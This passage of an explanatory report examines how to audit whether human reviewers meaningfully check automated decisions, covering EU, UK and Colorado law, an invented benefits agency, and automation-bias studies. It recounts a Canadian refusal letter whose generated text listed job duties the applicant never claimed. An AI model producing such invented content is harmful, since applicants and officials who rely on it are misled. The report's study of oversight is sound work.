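# Auditing the human review of automated decisions in government and business

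## What a human-in-the-loop audit examines

A human-in-the-loop audit examines whether the people who are supposed to check automated decisions actually do so. Public agencies and companies use software to help decide who gets a visa, a loan, a benefit payment or a course of medical treatment, and many laws allow this as long as a person can review the result and change it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations, and the people they decide about, may wrongly believe that a human operator will catch whatever goes wrong.

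In a Canadian case from February 2026, the immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing and a post-doctoral position at McMaster University. The stated reason was that her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. But the letter listed duties such as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done or included in her application. As the Canadian lawyer Deidre Powell (2026) recounts in *When AI gets it wrong*, a disclaimer in the letter disclosed that the department had used generative AI (software that writes text in response to a prompt) in reviewing the application, and added that a human officer had verified all the generated content.

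Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, could not understand how any human had made the decision. *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (Peoples Gazette, 2026), an account of the Toronto Star's original report, quotes him as saying, "I would love to see what the officer saw." The department replied that an officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role. When Vukelic asked for reconsideration, the department reopened the file.

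IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published the same month, includes "keeping a human in the loop" among its safeguards against system errors and commits the department to validating AI-generated information against reliable sources. IRCC's briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* describes all refusals as the work of officers "after thorough review". An officer signed off on Adé's file, so the process was formally in order, but an audit would need evidence that the signature reflected a meaningful review.

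The officer may have signed without reading. Or the officer may have read a generated summary carefully but never opened the employment documents behind it, in which case the screen may have shown nothing that looked wrong. Or the officer may have noticed something odd but lacked the time or authority to pursue it. Each of these calls for a different fix, and the disclaimer is consistent with all of them. To tell them apart, an examiner would want the text the software produced, a log of which documents the officer opened and for how long, and the same officer's decisions on other files, especially those where the generated text was also wrong.

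Similar evidence has surfaced about the department's other work. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each application for temporary residence. Another lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, told the news site Daily Hive about refusal reasons that bore exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application. Neither proves that officers failed to review the applications, since two minutes may be enough for a very simple case, and an officer might read for a while and then save everything at once. But both are good reasons for an audit to look further.

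### The basic terms

An automated decision system is software, with or without machine learning, that makes a decision about a person or produces a score or recommendation that someone uses to make one. The EDPS also counts systems that run on fixed rules and contain no AI, but it doesn't count every recommendation tool. Where operators rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the tool as if it were running on its own.

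A significant decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as detention, refusal of treatment or loss of income. Adé's refusal was significant in this sense, but a shop's choice of which shoes to advertise to her would not be.

The reviewer checks the system's output in individual cases. Two organisations affect that work, the provider and the deployer, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes both terms from the EU's AI Act. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses it under its own authority. If a hospital buys a triage tool, the hospital is the deployer and the company that built the tool is the provider. A ministry that writes software for its own use is both. Auditors need the distinction because either organisation can cause bad review. The provider usually determines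 what the reviewer sees on the screen and what the system logs. The deployer decides how many files the reviewer gets each day and what happens to reviewers who disagree with the software more often than a manager would like.

An audit is a planned examination that compares what an organisation does with criteria fixed beforehand, using evidence that another examiner could check, and ends in a reported finding. A human-in-the-loop audit examines whether human review is meaningful, which means that the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, and uses them (the wording of the legal test varies between laws). An organisation can provide all four, and write them into a policy, and still have a reviewer who doesn't use them.

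### Where the person stands

People use "human in the loop" for arrangements that have little in common. Baum and Laux mention an annotator who labels difficult training examples selected by a learning system, and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would reserve the phrase for systems that learn from human feedback, because these do contain a loop, but they point out that nobody designs such loops to provide oversight. An annotator's work improves the next version of the software but doesn't help an applicant whose file the current version is processing.

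Baum and Laux suggest a better way of sorting these arrangements, which is to ask what the process does when the person does nothing.

If a person must approve each case, no decision can take effect without that approval, so cases wait when the reviewer is on holiday. Baum and Laux call this a gate, and it is what "human in the loop" means in the strict sense.

A person who monitors and intervenes can stop or change a decision before it takes effect, but decisions go out by default. Baum and Laux call this arrangement a switch, and the usual name is "human on the loop". On a screen, the difference from approval can be tiny. "Approve this refusal" and "this refusal will issue in one hour unless you object" might appear on the same button in the same place. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role has nevertheless changed in kind, and for an auditor they seem clearly right, because under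 a veto window an overworked reviewer's unread files become decisions. A well-known scale of automation levels, published in 2000 by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, instead puts the two on neighbouring steps, as though they differed only slightly in the machine's authority.

The remaining position belongs to the person who sets rules and reads aggregate results. This person might choose the score above which the software recommends refusal, or read a weekly log and order a correction. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "human-in-command" for someone who determines how the system works at a high level. Changes made in this position apply only to later cases, so an applicant refused on Monday stays refused. A manager who reviews a week's refusals before the agency issues them can still stop any one of them, and so counts as a monitor or an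 approver despite the delay.

One person may hold more than one of these positions. A team leader who both confirms refusals and studies the team's statistics, for example, would be judging figures that partly reflect her own decisions. Baum and Laux think this double role is sometimes unavoidable, since the only person who could plausibly oversee a system may be the one who operates it. They propose having someone independent review the aggregate results and designing the system to reveal disagreements between the operator and an outside benchmark. They admit that this reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

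### The reviewer who approves everything

A reviewer can be required for every decision and still have no influence on the outcomes. Consider a reviewer who clicks "approve" on every automated decision without reading the file. No refusal can be issued without that click, so the reviewer is in the loop by even the strictest definition. Yet if a timer approved each decision after ninety seconds instead, every applicant would get the same answer.

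Baum and Laux hold that oversight requires more than a place in the process. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially, so a person who merely clicks is not an overseer. The EDPS takes a similar view. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias), the process is in effect automated.

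Sometimes the fault is in the design of the process, and a more diligent reviewer would not help. Chiodo and colleagues use an idea from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. They model the human as an "oracle", an outside source that the machine consults at certain points, and ask whether the oracle's answer can change the result. A consultation is a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, and stopping the machine does not count as an output. If the person can only let the process continue or halt it, they call the arrangement "trivial monitoring". In their example of a route planner, a driver who can only accept or reject one route is a trivial monitor. A driver who chooses among several routes makes a real contribution at the end of the process, and one who works out the destination, timing and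 stops with the machine, step by step, is involved throughout.

"Trivial" is perhaps too harsh a word for the power to stop a machine, which Chiodo and colleagues themselves grant is a crucial safety role. That power matters a great deal with a weapon or a car, but it helps someone waiting for a benefit less, because stopping a refusal doesn't get them paid. An auditor therefore has to find out both whether the reviewer could have changed the outcome and whether the reviewer did the work. The auditor can mostly learn the first from the software and the deployer's rules, but has to study the reviewer's behaviour to learn the second.

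Behaviour is hard to interpret, though, because a careful reviewer can leave the same record as a careless one. Suppose the software correctly recommends refusal in all 200 files that reach a reviewer this week. A reviewer who studies every page will confirm all 200 refusals, and so will one who reads nothing. Baum and Laux discuss a version of this problem in connection with monitors who watch and rightly don't intervene. They say such a monitor makes no difference to the actual output but is not idle, because the monitor would have prevented a defective one. The same holds for someone who approves each case. The two reviewers differ in what they would have done with a wrong recommendation, and an auditor can learn this only by looking at wrong recommendations, either found among past files or made up for the audit.

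Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when people make a system look good by mentioning a human in the loop without saying what that human achieves. They advise anyone who hears a working decision system described as having a human in the loop to ask what effect the person has and whether there is any evidence of it, and auditors ask the same questions systematically.

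### Another kind of audit with the same name

"Human-in-the-loop audit" can also mean an audit of software in which people judge the outputs. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes one for generative AI. A human auditor tries prompts that may draw harmful responses, inspects the results, reflects on the failures and reports them, with AI agents helping at each step. Staff responsible for the system then review the combined findings from many sessions.

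Gibbs (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, uses "auditor" to mean something closer to a reviewer. An AI system proposes a stream of decisions, each with a confidence score, and a rule determines which ones go to a human expert, who accepts or corrects them. The aim is to consult the expert as rarely as possible while keeping the share of AI errors that go unaudited below a limit that the user sets. Gibbs proves that his methods stay within the limit, and in experiments on tasks such as screening harmful requests they needed much less human work than the alternatives. But the limit applies only to errors that never reach the expert. The guarantee can hold even when the expert accepts wrong decisions, so an audit of the human review has to examine the errors that the expert misses.

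An audit of the software can still help a lot with an audit of the reviewers. When qualified people identify the errors in a sample of the system's outputs, they produce the list of errors that the approval record lacks. The auditor can then check what the reviewers did with each one. The same work shows which kinds of case the software tends to get wrong, so the auditor knows where to look and can write realistic test files. The people who judge the sample also need checking, because if they see the software's answer before forming a view, they may lean towards it just as the reviewers do.

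### An invented agency

A hypothetical public agency receives 60,000 applications a year for an income-support payment. Software it bought from a company recommends refusing 12,000 of them, or one in five. The agency grants the other 48,000 without human review. Its rules require a person to confirm each refusal before it takes effect. Two full-time reviewers divide these cases equally, so each handles 6,000 a year, and only one reviewer sees each file. A reviewer who disagrees with the software can grant the application.

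The agency is the deployer and the company is the provider. A refusal is a significant decision because it costs the applicant income. The two reviewers are in the loop in the strict sense because they approve each refusal. The head of the unit, who reads the monthly totals and can ask the company to change the software's settings, has the role of setting rules and reading aggregate results.

Suppose the agency's register shows at the end of the year that reviewers confirmed all 12,000 refusals. The agency could truthfully announce that a human had approved every one. But the register would look the same whether the software made no mistakes, in which case applicants lost nothing by this, or the reviewers approved every mistake it made.

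To find out whether the reviewers really checked the cases, the audit has to follow a sensible order. Someone must first decide which of the 60,000 cases need a person, and whether two people can give that many files real attention. The auditor then sets the criteria before seeing any results, because it is very tempting to choose a standard afterwards that the agency happens to meet. Next, the auditor reads the records, which takes fairly little effort and can expose the most obvious failures, such as a reviewer who confirmed files without opening them. After that, the auditor tests the reviewers on cases where the right answer is known, since a year of confirmations cannot show whether a reviewer was careful or just lucky. The auditor reports the findings to a body with the power to act on them. If the review was only a formality, that body has to make the agency fix it and reopen the refusals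 that nobody really checked.

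## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Lawmakers have given the human reviewer several jobs. Under the data protection laws of the EU and the UK, a decision falls outside the special rules on automated decisions if a person is properly involved in it. The EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to appoint people to oversee it. A Colorado law that applies from January 2027 lets someone who gets a bad outcome ask for a human to look at the case again. An auditor has to know which of these jobs a reviewer was meant to do before judging how well they did it.

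### The EU's restriction on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", but only when the decision is significant.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 22 as a ban in principle on fully automating significant decisions, so an organisation can breach it even if the applicant never claims the right or complains. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

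A human can therefore be involved before or after a decision goes out. If a caseworker really decides before a refusal is sent, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. If the software decides alone under one of the exceptions, a caseworker must be available afterwards to anyone who asks. The invented agency, whose two reviewers confirm every refusal, is relying on human review before the refusal is sent.

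Article 22 doesn't specify how much that caseworker has to do, and it doesn't mention authority, training or evidence. Those who interpret it have filled the gap. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the restricted decisions as those taken without "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that doesn't appear in Article 22. The EDPS similarly treats a process as automated if the operator accepts outputs mainly because a machine produced them.

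*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerns whether calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question about scoring to the CJEU.

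The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score has "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation, which SCHUFA plainly produced by automated means. For the effect on the applicant, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank receiving an insufficient score refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

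The court was partly trying to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of how the scoring worked. The bank might owe her one, but it generally wouldn't have the information to provide it.

After this judgment, a bank can't assume that an employee's signature at the end of the process is enough. But the judges did not examine how bank employees use scores. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders who draw "strongly" on scores. The judges set no percentage above which a score becomes decisive. The loophole that worried them also involved separate companies, whereas an agency that runs its own software may hold the relevant information itself. The main argument still seems to apply to such an agency, since an applicant is no better off when the score and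 the signature come from the same organization.

An auditor can at least count whether something happens in "almost all cases". The invented agency issued a refusal in all 12,000 cases where the software recommended one, which is good evidence that the software played a determining role, though not that the reviewers were careless.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, in a package separate from the recent amendments to the AI Act. In October 2026, Rijo still described the existing article as the rule in force. Auditors should use its wording unless an amendment takes effect.

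### The AI Act's duty to appoint an overseer

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems still apply when a person is added to the process. Articles 14 and 26 also cover systems that only make recommendations for people to act on. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose and use. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers general questions from staff with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness.

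Article 14 is mainly about design, and so falls mostly on the provider. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* (2026) lists what the people assigned to this task must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
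- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

These requirements all concern what a person must be *able* to do. A provider could meet them all with a system that any competent reviewer could override, even if no reviewer ever did. The requirement on automation bias is particularly weak, because a reviewer can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it.

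Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for instance by their faces). A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

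The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor how the system operates, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Beyond that, they are free to organise the work as they like. An auditor who wants to examine a whole year of decisions should ask early how long the organisation keeps its logs, because it may have only the last six months.

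IAPP reports that when teams must show they comply with the rule on assigning oversight, they tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Even if the chart identifies the overseer, it can't show whether that person knows how to read a score or has ever changed a decision.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive fields listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU's product safety laws. The stated reasons include delays in writing the technical standards and in setting up the national bodies meant to assess compliance.

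If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the duties begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A private lender could therefore keep using an old scoring system indefinitely without coming under Articles 14 and 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design doesn't change. The invented agency has until then if its software counts as high-risk, was in service before December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly. An audit today can assess how ready the agency is, but it can't find a breach of duties that haven't started.

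The same amendments softened the more general duty to ensure that staff have sufficient "AI literacy", and organisations now have to take measures that support its development. For high-risk systems, an auditor should still look to Article 26 for what the appointed overseers need, since general awareness training may teach them little about the system whose decisions they are checking.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

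The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) notes that the change isn't retroactive, so an auditor who samples UK files from before and after that date has to apply two laws.

Article 22A, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament wrote the word "meaningful" into the law, which interpreters of the EU's article have had to supply themselves. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's reliability, health or performance at work.

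Failing the test now has milder consequences, though. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions as long as they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for especially sensitive information, such as health data.

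The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, explains what the regulator would count as meaningful human involvement. Reviewers should assess the decision while their assessment can still affect the outcome. They should be able to influence the decision and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should take the relevant data and factors into account. The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision they make about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked files get no human involvement.

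The reviewer has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, and neither does entering the data if the software then decides. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human was involved, and an auditor can ask to see those records.

One of the ICO's examples is less demanding than its criteria. An employer's clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and the HR manager reviews that data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. But a manager who looked only at the clocking data could not tell if the clock was wrong or the employee had permission to come in late. Before accepting this as a real review, an auditor would want to know what else the manager could see, and whether managers at this employer had ever decided against a warning.

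The ICO has probably not published the final guidance yet. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO had planned to publish the final version in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026). But on 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, expected in 2027, which courts will have to take into account. The draft guidance is a good indication of what the ICO would look for, but its details could still change.

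### Colorado's definition of human review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) defines "meaningful human review" for decisions made from 1 January 2027 in fields such as employment, housing, lending and insurance. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained to conduct the review, and consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data used and the main factors that produced it. The reviewer must not "default to the system output".

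Two of these conditions go further than the AI Act's articles on oversight. For instance, an officer who read only a generated summary in Kémy Adé's immigration case would not have considered the primary evidence. The condition about not defaulting concerns how the reviewer behaves, so a job description can't prove that anyone meets it.

But this demanding definition applies to a rather limited right. An adverse decision can take effect without any review. The consumer must then ask for one, and the company must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the state's first draft of the implementing rules, from August 2026, would have given companies 45 days to finish a review. A job would often have gone to someone else by then.

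Colorado's Department of Law adopted the rules on 19 November, after revising the draft. They become final 20 days after publication. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), a company deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable should consider the potential harm to the consumer, the cost, the technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review must support its reasons with specific evidence, which an auditor can then read. A federal court order restricts enforcement while a lawsuit is pending.

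A system falls under the Act if its output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the person. A company can't avoid the Act by having an employee sign the decision. However, the Act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. This exclusion makes sense for a tool that puts documents in date order, but it is harder to defend for one that writes summaries, because an invented job duty in a summary could mislead a reviewer as badly as a wrong score.

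The Act lists public benefits among its fields, but the Department interprets it as not applying to state and local governments. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department only encourages them to comply voluntarily. On that reading, if the invented agency belonged to the state of Colorado, its applicants would have no right to a review under this law.

### Turning the legal elements into questions

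The table compares what these rules require of a reviewer and adds a question an auditor could answer for each element. It omits GDPR Article 22 because the only element that article specifies is timing, and only for the human intervention a person can obtain after a fully automated decision.

| Element | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | ICO draft guidance | Colorado's Act | Question for the auditor |
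|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Authority to oversee; ability to override | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to approve, modify or override | Can the reviewer change a result without a manager's approval, and what happened to those who did? |
| Training | Necessary competence and training | Suitable training and qualifications | Training to conduct the review | Did the training include this system's known errors, and did anyone test the reviewers afterwards? |
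| Access to evidence | Not named | Takes relevant data and factors into account | Considers relevant, available primary evidence | Which original documents could the reviewer open, and which did he or she open in this case? |
| Understanding of the output | Knows capacities and limitations; interprets output correctly | Understands logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knows intended use, limitations, kinds of input and main factors | Can the reviewer explain what led to this result and what might make it wrong? |
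| Time | Not named, though "support" may include it | Not named | Not named | How long does a careful review take, and how long does the reviewer have? |
| Not defaulting to the output | Able to stay aware of automation bias | Involvement is active, not a token gesture | Does not default to the output | What did the reviewer do in cases where the system was wrong? |
| Before or after the effect | Oversight during use; two people check a biometric match before action | Before the organisation applies the decision | After an adverse outcome, on request | Had the decision already taken effect when the reviewer looked at it? |

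The row on time is nearly empty, which is odd, since a shortage of time can make most of the other requirements ineffective. An auditor can still derive a time standard from those requirements. If reading the primary evidence in a typical file takes twelve minutes and the schedule allows four, reviewers can't be considering that evidence in most cases, however well trained they are. The deployer would have to explain how reviewers could consider the evidence in the time allowed.

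Several rows also show that the rules treat reviewers' capacity and conduct differently. An auditor can check much of the AI Act column from manuals, appointment letters and a demonstration of the software. To check Colorado's requirement that a reviewer not default to the output, the auditor has to study what reviewers did.

### Why an organisation might want a reviewer in name only

The special duties under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR and the UK's replacement for it apply only when a decision is solely automated, so organisations have a reason to put someone in the process whether or not that person achieves anything. If the invented agency persuades everyone that its reviewers are meaningfully involved, the GDPR doesn't require it to meet one of the three exceptions, give applicants the article's right to human intervention, or provide the extra explanation of how the system works.

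A token human check can leave applicants worse off than no check at all. Two people might receive the same mistaken refusal from different agencies. In the first agency, software decides alone, and the applicant can insist that a human look at the case. In the second, an official clicks "confirm" without reading the case, and the agency tells the applicant that a human has already decided. The second applicant may have an ordinary right of appeal, but to use the rights in Article 22 he first has to show that the official did not really review his case, without ever having seen the official's screen.

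The SCHUFA judgment weakens this incentive, because an organisation can no longer rely on a human signature to keep a decisive score outside the article. In the UK, fully automating a significant decision is now usually lawful, so organisations have less reason to add a nominal reviewer. They have as much reason as before where sensitive data would still make full automation unlawful. In every case, the safeguards also cost money, because someone has to respond to people who ask for human intervention.

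Colorado's law gives companies a different incentive, to claim that the software hardly mattered. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) describes a presumption in the August draft rules that was meant to address this. If the software scored or classified a person, the decision-maker looked at the result, and the decision agreed with it, the state would presume that the software had materially influenced the decision. The company could rebut this, but it might have to keep evidence that a human had exercised independent judgment or relied on other documented factors.

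It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the company because it controls the records. The presumption would also have applied to careful reviewers who agreed with the software for good reasons of their own. For them, it would mostly have meant extra paperwork, and their notes would be useful to an auditor.

A system remains subject to the AI Act's rules even if its human reviewer is only nominal. The risk is that a deployer appoints such a reviewer and treats its oversight duty as fulfilled.

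### A reviewer who never uses her authority

Suppose one of the invented agency's reviewers is well trained, can open every document and has full power to grant an application that the software recommends refusing. She would not be punished for doing so, yet she confirms all 6,000 of her refusals in a year without reading the files. Suppose also that each of the four sets of rules applied to her.

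Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, the reviewer's refusals would probably count as solely automated decisions because the software determined the result every time, which is what mattered in the SCHUFA judgment. The EDPS's reading leads to the same conclusion. The agency would then need one of the article's three exceptions, and it may never have arranged one if it assumed that its reviewers kept its decisions outside the article.

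The AI Act would help an auditor less. The software lets her override it, as Article 14 requires. She has competence, training, authority and support, so the agency seems to have appointed a suitable person under Article 26. Neither article clearly requires her to read a file. An auditor might find more help in the provider's instructions, since deployers must take measures to ensure they use the system as instructed. If the instructions tell reviewers to compare each recommendation with the applicant's documents, an agency that lets her skip this has a compliance problem. If the instructions are vague, the agency may have formally complied.

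She clearly fails the ICO's criteria. She can change the outcome but does not consider the relevant data, and her involvement is the kind of token gesture that the guidance excludes. All 6,000 refusals would be solely automated decisions, and the people who received them would be entitled to safeguards that the agency probably never offered.

The reviewer doesn't meet Colorado's definition either, because she ignores the primary evidence and defaults to the system's output. But her year of clicking "confirm" would not by itself breach the duty to provide a review, which begins only when somebody asks for one. The company would breach that duty if an applicant requested a review, the company passed the request to her, and she clicked "confirm" again.

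Her case would be harder to judge if she read some of the files. If she studied one in ten properly and confirmed the rest without reading them, the agency could produce 600 thorough reviews, with notes, and would impress an auditor who asked for examples of her best work. By the ICO's reasoning on spot checks, the other 5,400 refusals would still be solely automated. To find them, an auditor has to choose the files at random instead of letting the agency pick.

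## What experiments show about people checking machines

A reviewer who reads every file can still miss the software's mistakes. Researchers first described this problem in aviation and have since run many experiments in which a machine gives people advice, some of it wrong, and the people then decide for themselves. They often do this badly, but how badly depends a great deal on the task and the person.

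### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake, which Green (2022) calls errors of commission and omission in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. A person commits an error of commission by following wrong advice despite evidence against it. A reviewer at the invented agency would do this if she confirmed a refusal for excessive income when the payslips in the file showed low pay. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine raised no alarm. The reviewer would make one if she overlooked a stranger's payslip in the file because the software, which usually flags misfiled documents, hadn't flagged it.

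People also reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe "algorithm aversion" as the tendency to trust an algorithm's opinion less than a human's, even when the algorithm has proved more accurate. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score in an audit that looked only for automation bias.

An auditor therefore needs two measures. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and the mistaken override rate is the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly change. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *m* the mistaken override rate, then review reduces the total number of errors only if

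*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *m*.

Suppose 600 of the agency's 12,000 recommended refusals (5%) are wrong, and the reviewers catch half of them. If they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 11,400 correct refusals, they fix 300 errors and add 228, so review still reduces the total. At 3% they add 342, and the agency ends up with more errors than if nobody had checked. This comparison counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad. Most people would probably think it worse to leave someone without an income than to pay someone who doesn't qualify, and on that view the reviewers could still be worth having.

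### Why rare errors are harder to notice

The condition above is very hard to meet when errors are rare. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the mistaken override rate, and if only 1% are wrong, more than 99 times.

Reviewers also look at files differently when errors are rare. A reviewer who has just seen 99 correct refusals has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, so she may explain away an odd detail that would otherwise have made her stop. At an error rate of 1%, each of the agency's reviewers would see about 60 wrong refusals among 6,000 files a year, or little more than one a week. Reviewers would get very little practice at recognising wrong refusals, and reading a file carefully would rarely reveal one.

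Better software can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with higher-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

Experimenters rarely reproduce the low error rates that reviewers face in real work, because it would take too long. At an error rate of 1%, each participant would have to check 1,200 cases to see 12 errors. Experimenters usually include far more errors than real work contains, which may keep participants unusually alert. A related study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), examined how a high share of cancers and the use of AI affected radiologists' readings. The radiologists read equal numbers of cancerous and healthy cases, whereas very few women in real screening have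 cancer.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. They assigned each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The system's suggested category was correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

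| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The left-hand column shows that radiologists in every group also erred about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right, which they could only do by departing from it.

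The study compares how radiologists did with good advice and with bad advice, but not how they did alone, so it doesn't show how much worse they did with bad advice than they would have done without the system. A radiologist could also reject a wrong suggestion and then choose a different wrong category, so the share who simply followed the system may have been smaller than the table suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, also notes that the system was simulated, so the results can't be generalised directly to practice. The study does show that specialists doing familiar work can fail to catch errors that they have the training to recognise.

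Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group had only 30 such readings, too few to conclude that false marks don't influence experts.

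*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's advice and could revise their estimates. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is those 38 cases divided by all 560 assessments. Because the total includes assessments where the advice was right or the expert already agreed with it, the low rate doesn't show that reviewers did better here than in the mammography results. It can't be converted into a catch rate without knowing how often wrong advice contradicted a correct first estimate. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

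### Recruiters and lenders given biased advice

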